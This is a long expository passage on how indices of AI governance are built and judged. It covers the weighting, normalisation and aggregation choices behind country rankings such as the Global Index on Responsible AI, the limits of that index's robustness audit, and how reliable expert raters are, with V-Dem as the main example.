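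Secrecy can also lower a government's score, because researchers can't give credit for policies they can't see. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who produced the Government AI Readiness Index for the consultancy Oxford Insights, say that their ranking probably underrates China because its government reveals little about its initiatives and data on deployment are hard to obtain. A closed country may therefore get no credit for good policies that outsiders can't see, but it may also avoid losing points for abuses that nobody can report.

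### Other indices inside the index

Fifteen of the 38 indicators come from datasets that other organisations compiled, mostly for purposes unrelated to AI. The rule of law measure comes from the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators. V-Dem, the democracy project, supplies measures of egalitarian democracy and of how far civil society can hold a government to account. Other indicators include the Global Peace Index, a cybersecurity index from the International Telecommunication Union, the gender gap in mobile internet use, and the share of electricity from low-carbon sources.

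There is a case for including these indicators, because an AI law probably does more good where courts work, and Adeleke and colleagues say they want to capture the conditions that help or hinder governance. But the indicators carry 30 percent of the weight, enough to give a country with no AI policy a respectable score.

Kosovo scored zero on AI policy and 3 on civil society, but 61 on general conditions. Its total is

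0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 3.08 + 0.3 × 60.94 = 18.59

which puts it 103rd, one place above Tajikistan, which scored 11 on AI policy. Nearly all of Kosovo's points come from general conditions. Furthermore, Kosovo had no data for seven of the fifteen general indicators, so the researchers filled the gaps, mostly with averages from similar countries. Its rank for responsible AI governance depends heavily on estimates about things other than AI.

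Low-carbon electricity can also add as much to a country's score as enforcement provisions in its AI laws. It is one of two general indicators in one of five dimensions, so moving from the lowest share in the sample to the highest adds 0.3 × ½ × ⅕, or 3 points out of 100. Having laws that provide for an enforcement body and monitoring on all 17 policy topics adds 0.6 × 1/22, or 2.7 points, compared with having the same laws without those provisions.

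Borrowed data also make it harder to check one index against another. *Data Critique*, a university project page, lists the Worldwide Governance Indicators and the same cybersecurity index among the sources of an earlier edition of the Oxford Insights index. According to EWMI's *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)*, a page from one of the index's partner organisations, other global indices have also incorporated the first edition of the Global Index. Two such rankings may agree that a country governs AI well partly because both use the same judgement about its courts. Similarly, any correlation between the Global Index and the rule of law would arise partly because the index includes rule-of-law data.

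### What the other indices rate

The other country indices use different evidence and measure different things. The *AGILE Index 2025* (2025), short for AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index, compares 40 countries. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, built the OECD.AI Index to track how its members carry out its recommendation on AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* covers readiness to govern the most advanced models.

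| Index | What it rates | Evidence | Who rates | Does it measure outcomes of governance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 | Responsible AI governance in 135 countries, 38 indicators | Public documents, reported misuse, 15 indicators from other datasets | Researchers in each country, checked by reviewers | No, apart from cases of government misuse |
| *AGILE Index 2025* | AI governance in 40 countries, 43 indicators | Policy documents and other sources | The project's own team | Its first edition had a pillar named "AI governance effectiveness" |
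| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | How far 195 governments can harness AI for the public, 69 indicators | Measures of policy, regulation and the economy | Oxford Insights' researchers | Aims to capture benefits from AI, not the effect of rules |
| OECD.AI Index 2026 | How OECD members carry out the OECD's AI recommendation, 28 indicators | AI-specific data, some of them new | OECD staff, advised by an expert group | No |
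| *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* | Readiness of 24 countries, 22 indicators | Public information up to August 2026 | The report's writing group | No, though it discusses AI incidents separately |

The first *AGILE Index* (2025) covered 14 countries, and its four pillars were the development of AI, the environment for governance, the instruments of governance, and effectiveness. The word "effectiveness" needs care, because a pillar with that name could hold useful information even if it didn't estimate what would have happened in the absence of governance.

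Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares how AI indices choose, group and weight their indicators, but deliberately leaves out the rankings, which differ a great deal between indices. The United States comes first in the Oxford Insights index and came first in the original AGILE Index, but it is 27th in the Global Index on Responsible AI. China is 8th in the Oxford Insights index and 42nd in the Global Index. Nigeria ranks higher in the Global Index (38th) than in the Oxford Insights index (70th).

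These results need not contradict one another, because the indices measure different things. The Oxford Insights index includes computing infrastructure and the maturity of a country's AI industry, and AGILE includes the country's level of AI development. The United States will do well on these measures however it regulates its companies. The Global Index gives most of its weight to policy documents and initiatives, which a country can have without an AI industry. Rankings that count computing infrastructure are little help in judging which government best protects people from AI.

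Even a single index can change what it measures from one year to the next. Earlier editions of the Oxford Insights index rated how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition rates how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, which also covers the wider economy and the management of risks. China rose from 23rd to 8th between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Iida and colleagues link the rise to growing evidence of China's abilities, but the change in what the index measures may also have contributed, and the two ranks alone are not enough to determine how much.

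The OECD is the most cautious about its own index, which it says is "not intended as a country ranking" and gives no absolute measure of how well a country has carried out the recommendation. It also warns against reading much into changes between years, because the indicators may change too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also warns readers not to treat its assessment as a ranking.

*Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, openly ranks 80 countries on their AI policies and practices. Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom lead that ranking, but South Korea is 37th in the Global Index.

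### What country indices are good for

The evidence behind the scores is often the most useful part of these indices. The Global Index publishes its data and scoring code and keeps archived copies of its sources. An official drafting rules on how government should disclose its algorithms can learn that only 18 percent of countries require such disclosure, then read Colombia's or Canada's directive to see how they did it. A trade union can learn that 39 countries have a document on protecting workers from harms connected with AI. Readers can use these facts without agreeing with the weights, and can check any they doubt by reading the law.

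Adams and colleagues seem to share this preference. They use simple counts in most of their report, and explain that it is clearer to say "only 55 countries" have a framework on children's rights than to give an average score of 28. The count also avoids the choices behind the score, such as how many training courses should count as much as a binding law.

Counts are also better for tracking change. The scoring rules of the Global Index changed so much between 2024 and 2026 that Adeleke and colleagues advise against comparing overall scores. They compare only matching kinds of evidence, such as whether a document exists and whether it is binding. On that basis, the average number of topics covered rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in Global South countries and from 8.2 to 11.1 in Global North countries. In the Global South, 78 percent of the documents' coverage was non-binding, against 42 percent in the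 North. These figures show fairly clearly how rules have spread, and a researcher could then study whether the binding ones changed what companies do.

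## How much does a ranking depend on the weights and the formula?

Once the makers of an index have scored each indicator, they have to turn the scores into one number. They put the indicators on a common scale (normalisation), decide how much each should count (weighting), and combine them with a formula (aggregation). Each step has several respectable methods, which can produce different rankings from the same evidence.

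An invented example shows how large the differences can be. Suppose raters have given a regulator, a safety institute and a standards body marks out of 100 for authority (legal powers), capacity and influence. The usual formula is a weighted average:

score = w₁ × authority + w₂ × capacity + w₃ × influence

where the weights add up to 1.

| | Regulator | Safety institute | Standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
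| Authority | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| Capacity | 30 | 90 | 50 |
| Influence | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| **Average, equal weights** | 53.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| **Average, half the weight on authority** | 62.5 | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| **Average, half the weight on capacity** | 47.5 | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| **Average, half the weight on influence** | 50.0 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| **Geometric mean, equal weights** | 47.6 | 37.8 | 49.3 |

With equal weights, the regulator, the institute and the standards body tie. If one indicator gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, any of the three institutions can come first, depending on which indicator gets half.

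The tied score of 53.3 also hides opposite rankings on strength and influence. Authority and capacity are both parts of an institution's strength, and their average is 60 for the regulator, 50 for the institute and 40 for the standards body. On influence, the standards body scores highest and the regulator lowest.

### Normalisation

Real indicators come in pounds, staff numbers and legal clauses, so index makers have to convert them before adding them up. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the organisation wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out nine ways to do it. The commonest are:

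- min-max: (x − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)
- standardisation: (x − mean) ÷ standard deviation
- distance to the leader: x ÷ highest

Any of these breaks the tie, even with equal weights. Min-max scaling gives the regulator 33.3, the institute 50.0 and the standards body 52.8. It stretches the marks for influence, which run only from 40 to 80, to the full range from 0 to 100. A point of influence now counts twice as much as a point of authority, although nobody decided to change the weights.

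Min-max scores also depend on which other institutions are in the ranking. Suppose the raters add an advisory forum with 10 for authority, 30 for capacity and 0 for influence. The range for influence now starts at 0, which raises the institute's score to 58.3 and leaves the standards body at 52.8, so the two swap places.

The Global Index on Responsible AI avoids this problem for its policy indicators. Adeleke and colleagues scale those against a fixed maximum of 22 points, so a country's policy scores do not depend on other countries' results. They scale the fifteen indicators borrowed from other datasets using the lowest and highest values in the sample, so a country's scores on those can still depend on other countries' results.

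Dividing by the leader's value has a different weakness, which is that the result depends on where the scale puts zero. In an OECD example, an index of temperature and humidity rises slightly from one year to the next if the temperatures are in Celsius but falls if they are in Fahrenheit. A scale of expert ratings from 1 to 5 has an arbitrary zero too. An institution rated 2 gets half the score of a leader rated 4, but if the same scale ran from 0 to 4, it would get a third.

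### Adding or multiplying

A weighted average lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another, and the weights determine how much. When authority has half the weight and influence a quarter, one point of authority makes up for two points of influence. In the Global Index, a country needs six extra points on civil society to make up for one lost on AI policy.

A geometric mean multiplies the marks instead of adding them. With equal weights, it is the cube root of authority × capacity × influence, and it gives uneven marks a lower score than even marks with the same average. The standards body comes first because it has no very low mark, while the institute drops to last because of its 10 for authority. A geometric mean also gives institutions more incentive to raise their lowest mark. If a new law raised the institute's authority from 10 to 20, its average would rise only from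 53.3 to 56.7, but its geometric mean would rise from 37.8 to 47.6.

The choice of formula can change a ranking a great deal with real data. The OECD tested several formulas on the Technology Achievement Index, using 23 countries and eight indicators such as patents and internet use. With equal weights, South Korea ranked 5th by the ordinary average and 16th by the geometric mean.

Which formula is better depends on how governance works, and in particular on whether strength in one quality can make up for weakness in another. If an institution without legal powers can achieve nothing, the geometric mean is right. But the UK AI Security Institute has almost no formal power, and a mark of zero for authority would make its geometric mean zero, however many models it tested and however much developers changed as a result. Someone who thinks voluntary cooperation can work should prefer the average.

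A third approach compares institutions in pairs and counts the indicators on which each scores higher, ignoring the size of the difference. The standards body beats the regulator on capacity and influence, and beats the institute on authority and influence, so it comes first. According to the OECD, weights are true measures of importance only in methods of this kind, because a surplus on one indicator cannot offset a deficit on another. However, a lead of 80 points counts the same as a lead of one, and the results can be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A.

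### Weights and importance

An indicator with a weight of 20 percent rarely accounts for a fifth of the result, though readers will probably assume it does. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) showed this for six well-known indices in *Ratings and rankings*. They measure an indicator's importance by how much less the final scores would vary, on average, if that indicator were fixed. When the relationship between the indicator and the final score is a straight line, this equals their squared correlation.

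If none of the safety institutes in a ranking can enforce anything, they all get the same mark for enforcement. Even if a rater gave enforcement half the weight, it would not separate them.

Paruolo and colleagues use the example of a university dean who gives equal weight to research, teaching and administration. All three marks vary by the same amount. Staff who do well at teaching also tend to do well at administration, with a correlation of 0.7, while research is unrelated to either. The squared correlations with the final score are

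- research: 1 ÷ (3 + 2 × 0.7) = 0.227
- teaching: (1 + 0.7)² ÷ (3 + 2 × 0.7) = 0.657

and administration has the same figure as teaching. Teaching therefore matters almost three times as much as research, although the dean gave them equal weight. The same thing would happen in a rating of AI governance institutions that gave equal weight to budget, staff and legal powers. Budget and staff usually rise together, so the rating would mostly reflect size.

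An indicator that varies more also has more influence on the scores. Suppose three unrelated indicators have equal weights, but one has seven times the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of each of the others. That indicator then accounts for 7 ÷ 9, or 78 percent, of the variance in the scores, and the other two account for 11 percent each.

In the Sustainable Society Index, two of the five parts, sustainable use of resources and "sustainable world", had the same weight of two sevenths. But holding the first constant would remove about two thirds of the variation in countries' scores, while holding the second constant would remove less than a tenth. The five parts of the Index of African Governance also had equal weights, but the part on the rule of law and corruption mattered more than the rest.

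Better weights often cannot correct this. For five of the indices, Paruolo and colleagues calculated which weights would give each part its stated importance. For four of the five, some weights would have had to be negative, so a country would lose points for doing well on those parts.

Something similar happens on a smaller scale in the Global Index. Adeleke and colleagues report that the fairness and non-discrimination indicator has a correlation of 0.93 with its dimension's score, while the environmental impact indicator has a correlation of 0.70. The two indicators have equal weights, but the squared correlations are 0.86 and 0.49. The team considered adjusting the weights but kept them equal because this was simpler and easier to explain. That is reasonable as long as nobody takes equal weights to mean equal influence on the score.

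Sometimes the weights hardly matter. The 2009 edition of the Human Development Index, which combined life expectancy, education and income, gave its four indicators weights from 11 to 33 percent. The indicators were so closely related that all of them were about equally important, and Paruolo and colleagues call weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". Almost any weights would produce a similar ranking, but mainly because the indicators overlap.

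### How to choose weights

Most index makers choose equal weights. This is still a judgement that every indicator matters the same amount, and its effect depends on how the list is drawn up. If a rater splits capacity into money, staff and computing power but leaves authority as one indicator, capacity gets three times the weight of authority. The OECD adds that equal weights can disguise the lack of a theory about what causes what. AI governance currently lacks such a theory, so equal weights may be the honest choice, but they don't show that the indicators matter equally.

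In a budget allocation, experts each get 100 points to divide among the indicators, and the average becomes the weights. The method is quick and easy to follow, but with more than about ten or twelve indicators, people struggle to keep their answers consistent. Experts may also give more points to whatever they think needs urgent action, even if other indicators matter more. The OECD recommends a panel with a wide range of experience. For the broadest questions, such as how to balance the economy against the environment, it thinks ordinary voters should set the weights. Those questions arguably include whether a legal power to halt a dangerous model matters more than scientific skill.

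Statistical methods such as principal components analysis derive weights from the correlations among the indicators. They keep correlated indicators, such as budget and staff, from counting twice, but the OECD points out that the resulting weights do not measure an indicator's importance. The methods also need many more cases than indicators, and any one category of AI governance institution has at most a few dozen, so they are of little use for rating these institutions.

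The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each country or institution the weights that favour it most, so none can complain of unfair treatment. It then compares each one's score with the best score that any of them gets under those weights. In the invented example, the regulator would put the most weight on authority, the institute on capacity and the standards body on influence, and each would get the maximum score of 1. This would still happen if every weight had to be at least a quarter. The method is useful for identifying institutions that are weak under any weights, but it often fails to rank the others.

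The OECD compared five ways of choosing weights for the Technology Achievement Index. Finland always came first (once in a three-way tie) and Sweden never fell below 4th, but Norway ranked anywhere from 5th to 16th and the Netherlands from 6th to 11th. Countries that do well at nearly everything often keep their places like this, while those with mixed records move a lot. Most AI governance institutions have mixed records, because they have different jobs.

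### The audit of the Global Index

The Global Index gives AI policy 60 percent of the weight, civil society 10 percent and general conditions 30 percent. These weights build on a budget allocation exercise that the index's own core team carried out for the first edition. That exercise gave 80 percent to government frameworks and actions and 20 percent to non-state actors, and general conditions entered the formula separately. Adeleke and colleagues say the new weights keep the same logic.

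That is only partly true. Government policy used to count four times as much as the work of groups outside government and now counts six times as much. The old exercise also couldn't have produced the 30 percent for general conditions. The team gives civil society a low weight because its influence is indirect and data on it are patchier. Allowing for patchy data is a sensible precaution, but the OECD warns that weighting by data quality favours whatever is easy to measure. Government documents are much easier to find than evidence that a campaign group changed a policy.

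To the team's credit, it published a test of how much such choices matter. Tests of this kind have two parts. Uncertainty analysis recalculates the ranking many times under different methods and records how far each country moves. Sensitivity analysis then works out which choice is responsible. One standard measure is

S = V(E[Y | X]) ÷ V(Y)

where Y is a country's rank, X is one choice, such as the formula, E is the average over all the other choices, and V is the variance. S is the share of the variation in rank that comes from that choice alone. It is the same quantity that Paruolo and colleagues use to measure an indicator's importance.

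In a simple uncertainty analysis of the invented example, the three weights are drawn at random, with every combination equally likely. The regulator comes first 39 percent of the time, the institute 37 percent and the standards body 24 percent. Each can also finish second or last, so the rank interval for all three is 1 to 3. A published ranking would reflect little except the choice of weights.

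The test used 47 variants for the Global Index. Of these, 42 combine one of seven ways of normalising the data, one of three sets of weights (official, equal or random) and one of two formulas (arithmetic or geometric). The other five use ranks or pairwise comparisons.

Some countries' ranks are stable. Norway came first and South Sudan last in every version of the ranking used to calculate the published intervals. No single indicator has much effect on the ranking either. Dropping low-carbon electricity, the most influential indicator, changed the ranks of the 135 countries by a combined total of only 34 places.

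Further down the table the ranks are much less secure. Even when the team considered only linear models, about a third of countries moved more than 10 places. The published intervals for particular countries include:

| Country | Published rank | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6 to 11 |
| Switzerland | 19 | 7 to 19 |
| United States | 27 | 21 to 33 |
| China | 42 | 40 to 72 |
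| Ukraine | 44 | 26 to 49 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48 to 79 |

China and South Africa are 35 places apart in the ranking, but their intervals overlap from 48th to 72nd. China is near the top of its interval and South Africa near the bottom of its own, so the official method ranks China about as high as any of the alternatives do and South Africa unusually low. Adeleke and colleagues don't explain these two cases, but the weights are a likely cause. For example, if one country scored 60 for policy, 10 for civil society and 50 for general conditions, and another scored 30, 70 and 60, the official weights would put the first ahead by 52 to 43, while equal weights would put the second ahead by 53 to 40.

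### What the published intervals leave out

The intervals in the table come from only 15 of the 47 variants, those that use an arithmetic average and linear normalisation. The team also dropped each country's highest and lowest rank among those 15. The intervals therefore exclude all the geometric averages, which moved the ranks more than any other choice.

Dropping the highest and lowest results probably makes little difference, because each set of weights appears in five of the 15 variants and at most two of those are dropped. Leaving out geometric averages is a more serious problem.

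Adeleke and colleagues defend it because they consider the narrower intervals easier to interpret and consistent with the index's method. Many countries also have zeros on the survey indicators, which would sharply lower their scores under a geometric mean. They also argue that because AI policy is a young field, it helps to let strengths make up for gaps.

The team had already reduced the effect of zeros by adding 50 to every score before taking the geometric mean and subtracting 50 afterwards, so the point about zeros is not persuasive. Kosovo, for example, has zero for AI policy and a published score of 18.6. An ordinary geometric mean would lower that score to zero, while the team's version lowers it to about 13.9. Ranks still moved more under this milder version than under any other change the team tested.

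The argument about consistency is weaker. An interval is supposed to show readers how much the ranking depends on the makers' choices, and it does this poorly if it leaves out the alternative that matters most. The claim about a young field is a reason to prefer the arithmetic average, perhaps a good one, but others could reasonably think that good courts and cheap phones shouldn't make up for having no AI policy. The team could have published both intervals.

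The Joint Research Centre reports that its 90 percent intervals for the 2025 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on innovation, do take account of the weights and the aggregation formula, as well as missing data. It also reports that every published rank falls within its interval. The World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency that publishes the index, invited the centre to audit it for the 15th year in a row, according to *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025).

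Adeleke and colleagues call the audit of the Global Index on Responsible AI "independent" but do not name the auditor. They say that it used an adapted version of a tool from the Joint Research Centre. Daniela Benavente, one of the seven people who wrote the index's methodology, also co-wrote the guide to that tool. Readers therefore can't tell how independent the auditor was, but anyone can repeat the calculations because the data and scoring code are public.

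### Stable but wrong

All 47 variants in the audit use the same set of marks and differ only in how they process them. The team concludes from the audit that the index is "reliable", but the audit did not test whether two researchers would give the same country the same marks.

For the same reason, none of the variants changes the scoring rules that cause the most trouble. In all of them, a training course earns as much as an independent oversight body, and a law can earn most of the available points three weeks after publication. If those rules are mistaken, all 47 rankings share the mistake, so their agreement with one another is not evidence that the rules are sound.

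A rating can also be stable but have little validity. A rating of safety institutes' effectiveness based on floor space, headcount and annual spending would pass a robustness test more easily than a careful rating that included legal powers and evidence of influence. The OECD says that robustness is "certainly not" enough, and that getting the underlying theory right is the main challenge. Checking whether a ranking agrees with events in the world requires a separate test.

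### Is some weighting unavoidable?

The usual defence of composite indices is that people have to make trade-offs anyway. A finance ministry that funds a testing institute instead of a regulator has judged that the institute matters more at the margin. An index at least makes its weights public, so people can dispute them. The OECD takes roughly this position, arguing that the lack of an objective way to set weights doesn't invalidate an index as long as the whole process is transparent.

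This is a good argument for stating weights when somebody has a decision to make. It is a weaker argument for publishing one ranking for everybody, because a single ranking applies its builder's preferences to every user. Publishing the weights also may not be enough to make a ranking transparent, since they can differ greatly from how much each indicator actually affects the ranking. Index makers could publish both the weights and each indicator's actual effect.

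Some comparisons do not need weights. In the invented example, the advisory forum scores 10 for authority, 30 for capacity and 0 for influence. No other institution scores lower on any of the three, so the forum comes last under any weights that give influence more than zero. The data do not support a ranking of the other three until somebody says what the ranking is for.

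## How far can expert raters be trusted?

Changing an index's weights doesn't change its underlying scores, and many of those scores are opinions. Nobody can look up how independent a regulator is in practice or how seriously developers take a safety institute's findings, so index makers have to ask experts, who err in fairly predictable ways.

### How raters go wrong

Raters use the same scale differently. On Rost's four-word scale, one analyst might call an arrangement "strained" as soon as it has a serious gap, while another keeps the word for arrangements close to collapse. They could know the same facts, hold the same opinion of the UK AI Security Institute and still rate it differently. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at V-Dem, which measures democracy and asks experts to score countries' freedom from political killings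 from 0 to 4. Strict and lenient experts will read answers such as "weakly respected" and "mostly respected" differently.

A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of an institution influences their answers to separate questions. A rater who admires an institution's engineers may also rate it higher for independence, which has little to do with engineering skill. The ratings are then more closely correlated than the qualities themselves.

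Raters also tend to read the same reports and newsletters, so one mistaken report can mislead a whole panel. Their politics may affect their ratings too. Now that ministers have narrowed the UK institute's remit to security, an analyst who worries most about discrimination will probably think worse of it, while one who worries most about losing control of AI may think better of it. But the evidence of such distortion in democracy ratings is weaker than one might expect. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, cite a test of V-Dem's corruption scores. In that test, experts who support the free market were no more likely to rate free-market economies as less corrupt.

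Most V-Dem experts score only one country, and most researchers for the Global Index on Responsible AI also worked on their own country. They know that country's institutions well but have little to compare them with, and experts tend to rate their own country somewhat more favorably than foreign experts do.

News can also affect how a rater judges the past. Anyone now scoring the UK institute's access to models in early 2026 would find it hard to forget the 17 days in September when American developers withheld their models. *Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-National Indicators* (2023) treats this effect as availability bias, the habit of judging by whatever comes to mind most easily.

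### Measuring agreement

We can't identify one rater's habits until someone else rates the same things. Rost worked alone, so we can't tell from his ratings which ones another analyst would share. Even a single source can be inconsistent, as when the Longterm Wiki gives the same grantmaker two different scores.

Suppose two raters label the same 20 institutions strong or weak. Each labels 16 of them weak, and the raters agree on 16 of the 20.

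| | Rater B: weak | Rater B: strong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: weak** | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| **Rater A: strong** | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | 16 | 4 | 20 |

They agree on 80 percent, which sounds good. But two people who handed out labels at random, each calling 80 percent of institutions weak, would both say "weak" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time and both say "strong" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. They would agree on 68 percent without looking at a single institution. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

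κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The low figure reflects a real problem, because the raters agreed on only two of the six institutions that at least one of them called strong.

*Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) follows a common convention under which a kappa above 0.6 is "substantial" and one below 0.2 is slight or poor. The convention is rough because kappa depends on the mix of cases. If each rater had called ten of the 20 institutions weak and they had still agreed on 16, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.6. A kappa from a sample of mostly weak institutions is therefore hard to compare with one from a balanced sample.

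Kappa in this form compares two raters and treats every disagreement alike. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, tolerates gaps where someone skipped an institution, and can take account of the order of the categories:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In the example, the raters disagree on 20 percent of institutions. Of their 40 labels, 32 are "weak" and 8 are "strong", so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 32 × 8 ÷ (40 × 39), or 0.328. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.328 = 0.39, close to kappa.

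On a scale like Rost's, alpha has the advantage of weighing disagreements by their size. Two analysts who choose "failing" and "strained" disagree much less than two who choose "failing" and "strong." If the steps are equal, alpha squares the distance between ratings, so a three-step disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement. If the size of the steps is unknown, an ordinal version measures the distance between two categories by how many ratings fall in and between them.

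Both statistics measure reliability. If two raters believe the same flattering press release, they will agree, and their kappa will go up.

### Why more raters may not help

The usual cure for a noisy rating is to ask more people and take the average. This works only as far as people make different mistakes. Suppose each rater's error has variance s², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r. The average of k raters then has an error variance of

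s² × [(1 − r) ÷ k + r]

Adding raters shrinks the part of the error variance that comes from each rater's individual errors, (1 − r) ÷ k, but not the part that comes from errors they share, r. The table gives the fraction of a single rater's error variance that remains.

| Raters | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| 20 | 5% | 24% | 52.5% |
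| 100 | 1% | 20.8% | 50.5% |

If raters' errors have a correlation of r = 0.5, averaging their scores removes at most half the error variance of a single rater, so a panel of any size is no more accurate than two raters whose errors are unrelated. Five raters with r = 0.2 are more accurate than a hundred with r = 0.5. A panel on AI governance would therefore gain more from adding a former regulator, a trade unionist and a developer's compliance officer than from adding twenty more policy researchers who read the same reports.

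Nobody seems to have measured r for experts on AI governance. It is difficult to measure because raters can agree by sharing an error or by judging the institution correctly. Telling these apart requires independent evidence of the institution's effectiveness.

### How V-Dem corrects its experts

V-Dem has the most developed method for dealing with raters' errors. More than 4,200 experts contribute, and about five independently answer each question for each country and year. V-Dem does not simply average their answers.

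Pemstein and colleagues assume instead that a country has a true value, z, on a continuous scale that nobody can observe. Each expert perceives z with some random error, whose typical size, σ, differs from expert to expert. The expert then turns this perception into a score using personal thresholds, τ. The probability that an expert gives score k is

F((τₖ − z) ÷ σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z) ÷ σ)

where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors.

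Suppose that Anna and Ben both judge a country whose true value is 0.5, and both have a typical error of 0.5. Anna gives a 3 or higher when her perception is above 0, while Ben is stricter and does so only when his is above 1. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Anna has an 84 percent chance of giving at least a 3 and Ben has a 16 percent chance, although they perceive the country equally well. An expert with Anna's threshold and a typical error of 2 would have a 60 percent chance, which is close to a coin toss.

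V-Dem's statistical model uses all the scores to estimate the countries' values and the experts' thresholds and reliability together. An expert whose scores conflict with everyone else's gets a large σ and less weight.

Expert ratings are hard to compare across countries. If Anna rates only Norway and gives it a 3, and Ben rates only Peru and gives it a 2, we can't tell from their scores alone whether Norway is doing better or Ben is stricter. To help compare raters' standards, V-Dem asks some experts to rate a second country over a long period, and others to rate several countries for a single year. Since 2016 it has also used anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries that any expert can rate. If Anna gives a vignette a 3 and Ben gives it a 2, the gap between Norway and Peru may come entirely from Ben's strictness. Nearly 80 percent of returning experts often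 answer the vignettes, and V-Dem rewrites vignettes that experts rank inconsistently.

V-Dem publishes an interval around each estimate. To keep the intervals from being too narrow, Pemstein and colleagues treat any stretch of years in which no expert changed a score as one observation. Otherwise, decades of identical top marks for a northern European country would make its experts look very reliable, even though each may have made one judgement and applied it to the whole period.

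Pemstein and colleagues compared the model with plain averages of expert ratings of freedom from political killings in the Netherlands. With plain averages, the intervals for all periods since 1900 overlapped substantially, even those for the Nazi occupation and the peaceful decades after it. The model's estimate for the occupation was clearly worse than for those decades.

V-Dem advises users that when two intervals don't overlap, the difference isn't due to measurement error. This is sound for errors that vary between experts. But if most of the experts on a country share a mistake, the model will treat the one who avoids it as unreliable and give that person less weight.

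V-Dem's full method would be difficult to copy for AI governance institutions because there are so few of them. Suppose 30 experts each rate five of 30 institutions on a four-point scale, giving 150 ratings per question. The model would have to estimate three thresholds and a reliability for each expert, plus a true value for each institution, which makes 150 unknowns. V-Dem compensates for sparse ratings with assumptions about how far experts are likely to differ, but here the estimates would depend heavily on those assumptions.

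Vignettes are the part most worth borrowing. Every expert could rate the same imaginary institute, with 100 technical staff, no power to compel disclosure, and access agreements with three of the five largest developers. Five such descriptions would double the number of ratings and add few unknowns to estimate.

### Have democracy experts grown too pessimistic?

V-Dem's expert-based scores show a modest global decline in democracy over roughly the past decade. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng suspect that this reflects a change in how experts rate countries more than a change in the countries themselves. They looked at facts that take little judgement to record and found that incumbents have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s. Attempts to get round term limits have not become more common either. The number of journalists in jail has risen, but the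 number killed for their work has fallen.

Little and Meng suggest that heavy coverage of "democratic backsliding" has made experts everywhere harsher. V-Dem's model corrects for strict and lenient experts, but it assumes each expert's standards stay the same over time. Little and Meng also consider whether leaders have turned to subtler methods, but they would then expect those leaders to be winning more elections.

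Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, replied in 2024 that facts about elections do not capture most of what has changed. Modern autocrats put pressure on the press, the courts and civil society while continuing to hold elections. Knutsen and colleagues also criticise the index Little and Meng built from 12 of their indicators, because it gives term limits as much weight as the right to vote and 43 percent of its yearly country scores are missing data for at least a quarter of the indicators.

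They then looked for signs of growing pessimism in V-Dem's own data. If experts in general had become more pessimistic, scores should have fallen in nearly every country. Between 2012 and 2022, however, the electoral democracy index clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100. Scores for censorship and freedom of expression fell more often than scores for elections. These results are evidence against a uniform drift, though heavier press coverage might have made experts more pessimistic mainly about the countries in the news.

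Experts can also revise their old scores, and an expert who had become harsher might mark down earlier years as well. Between the 2019 and 2023 releases, fewer than 1.4 percent of experts changed their scores for any of the 23 indicators that Knutsen and colleagues checked, and the changes did not lean towards pessimism. This is limited evidence that experts had not become harsher, since revising old scores takes effort and an expert could apply a harsher standard only to new years. Knutsen and colleagues acknowledge that if all of a country's experts became stricter together, the model probably couldn't correct for it.

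In a later experiment, V-Dem researchers surveyed 334 of the project's experts, 88 percent of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues 2025, *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*). About half, chosen at random, answered a question about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country. If pessimism about the world affects country ratings, this group should have rated their own countries' trends more negatively than the other experts did.

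| Trend in the expert's own country, from 0 (much worse) to 1 (much better) | Local question first | Global question first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The researchers had added restaurants as a topic with no plausible link to democracy. Thinking about global democracy made experts significantly more pessimistic about restaurants but not about democracy at home. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts keep their own subject separate from general pessimism. The results don't quite establish this, because the intervals for the two effects mostly overlap and the effect on democracy could be as large as the effect on restaurants. The experiment also only reminded experts of a belief that nearly all of them already held, which is a much weaker influence than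 years of alarming headlines.

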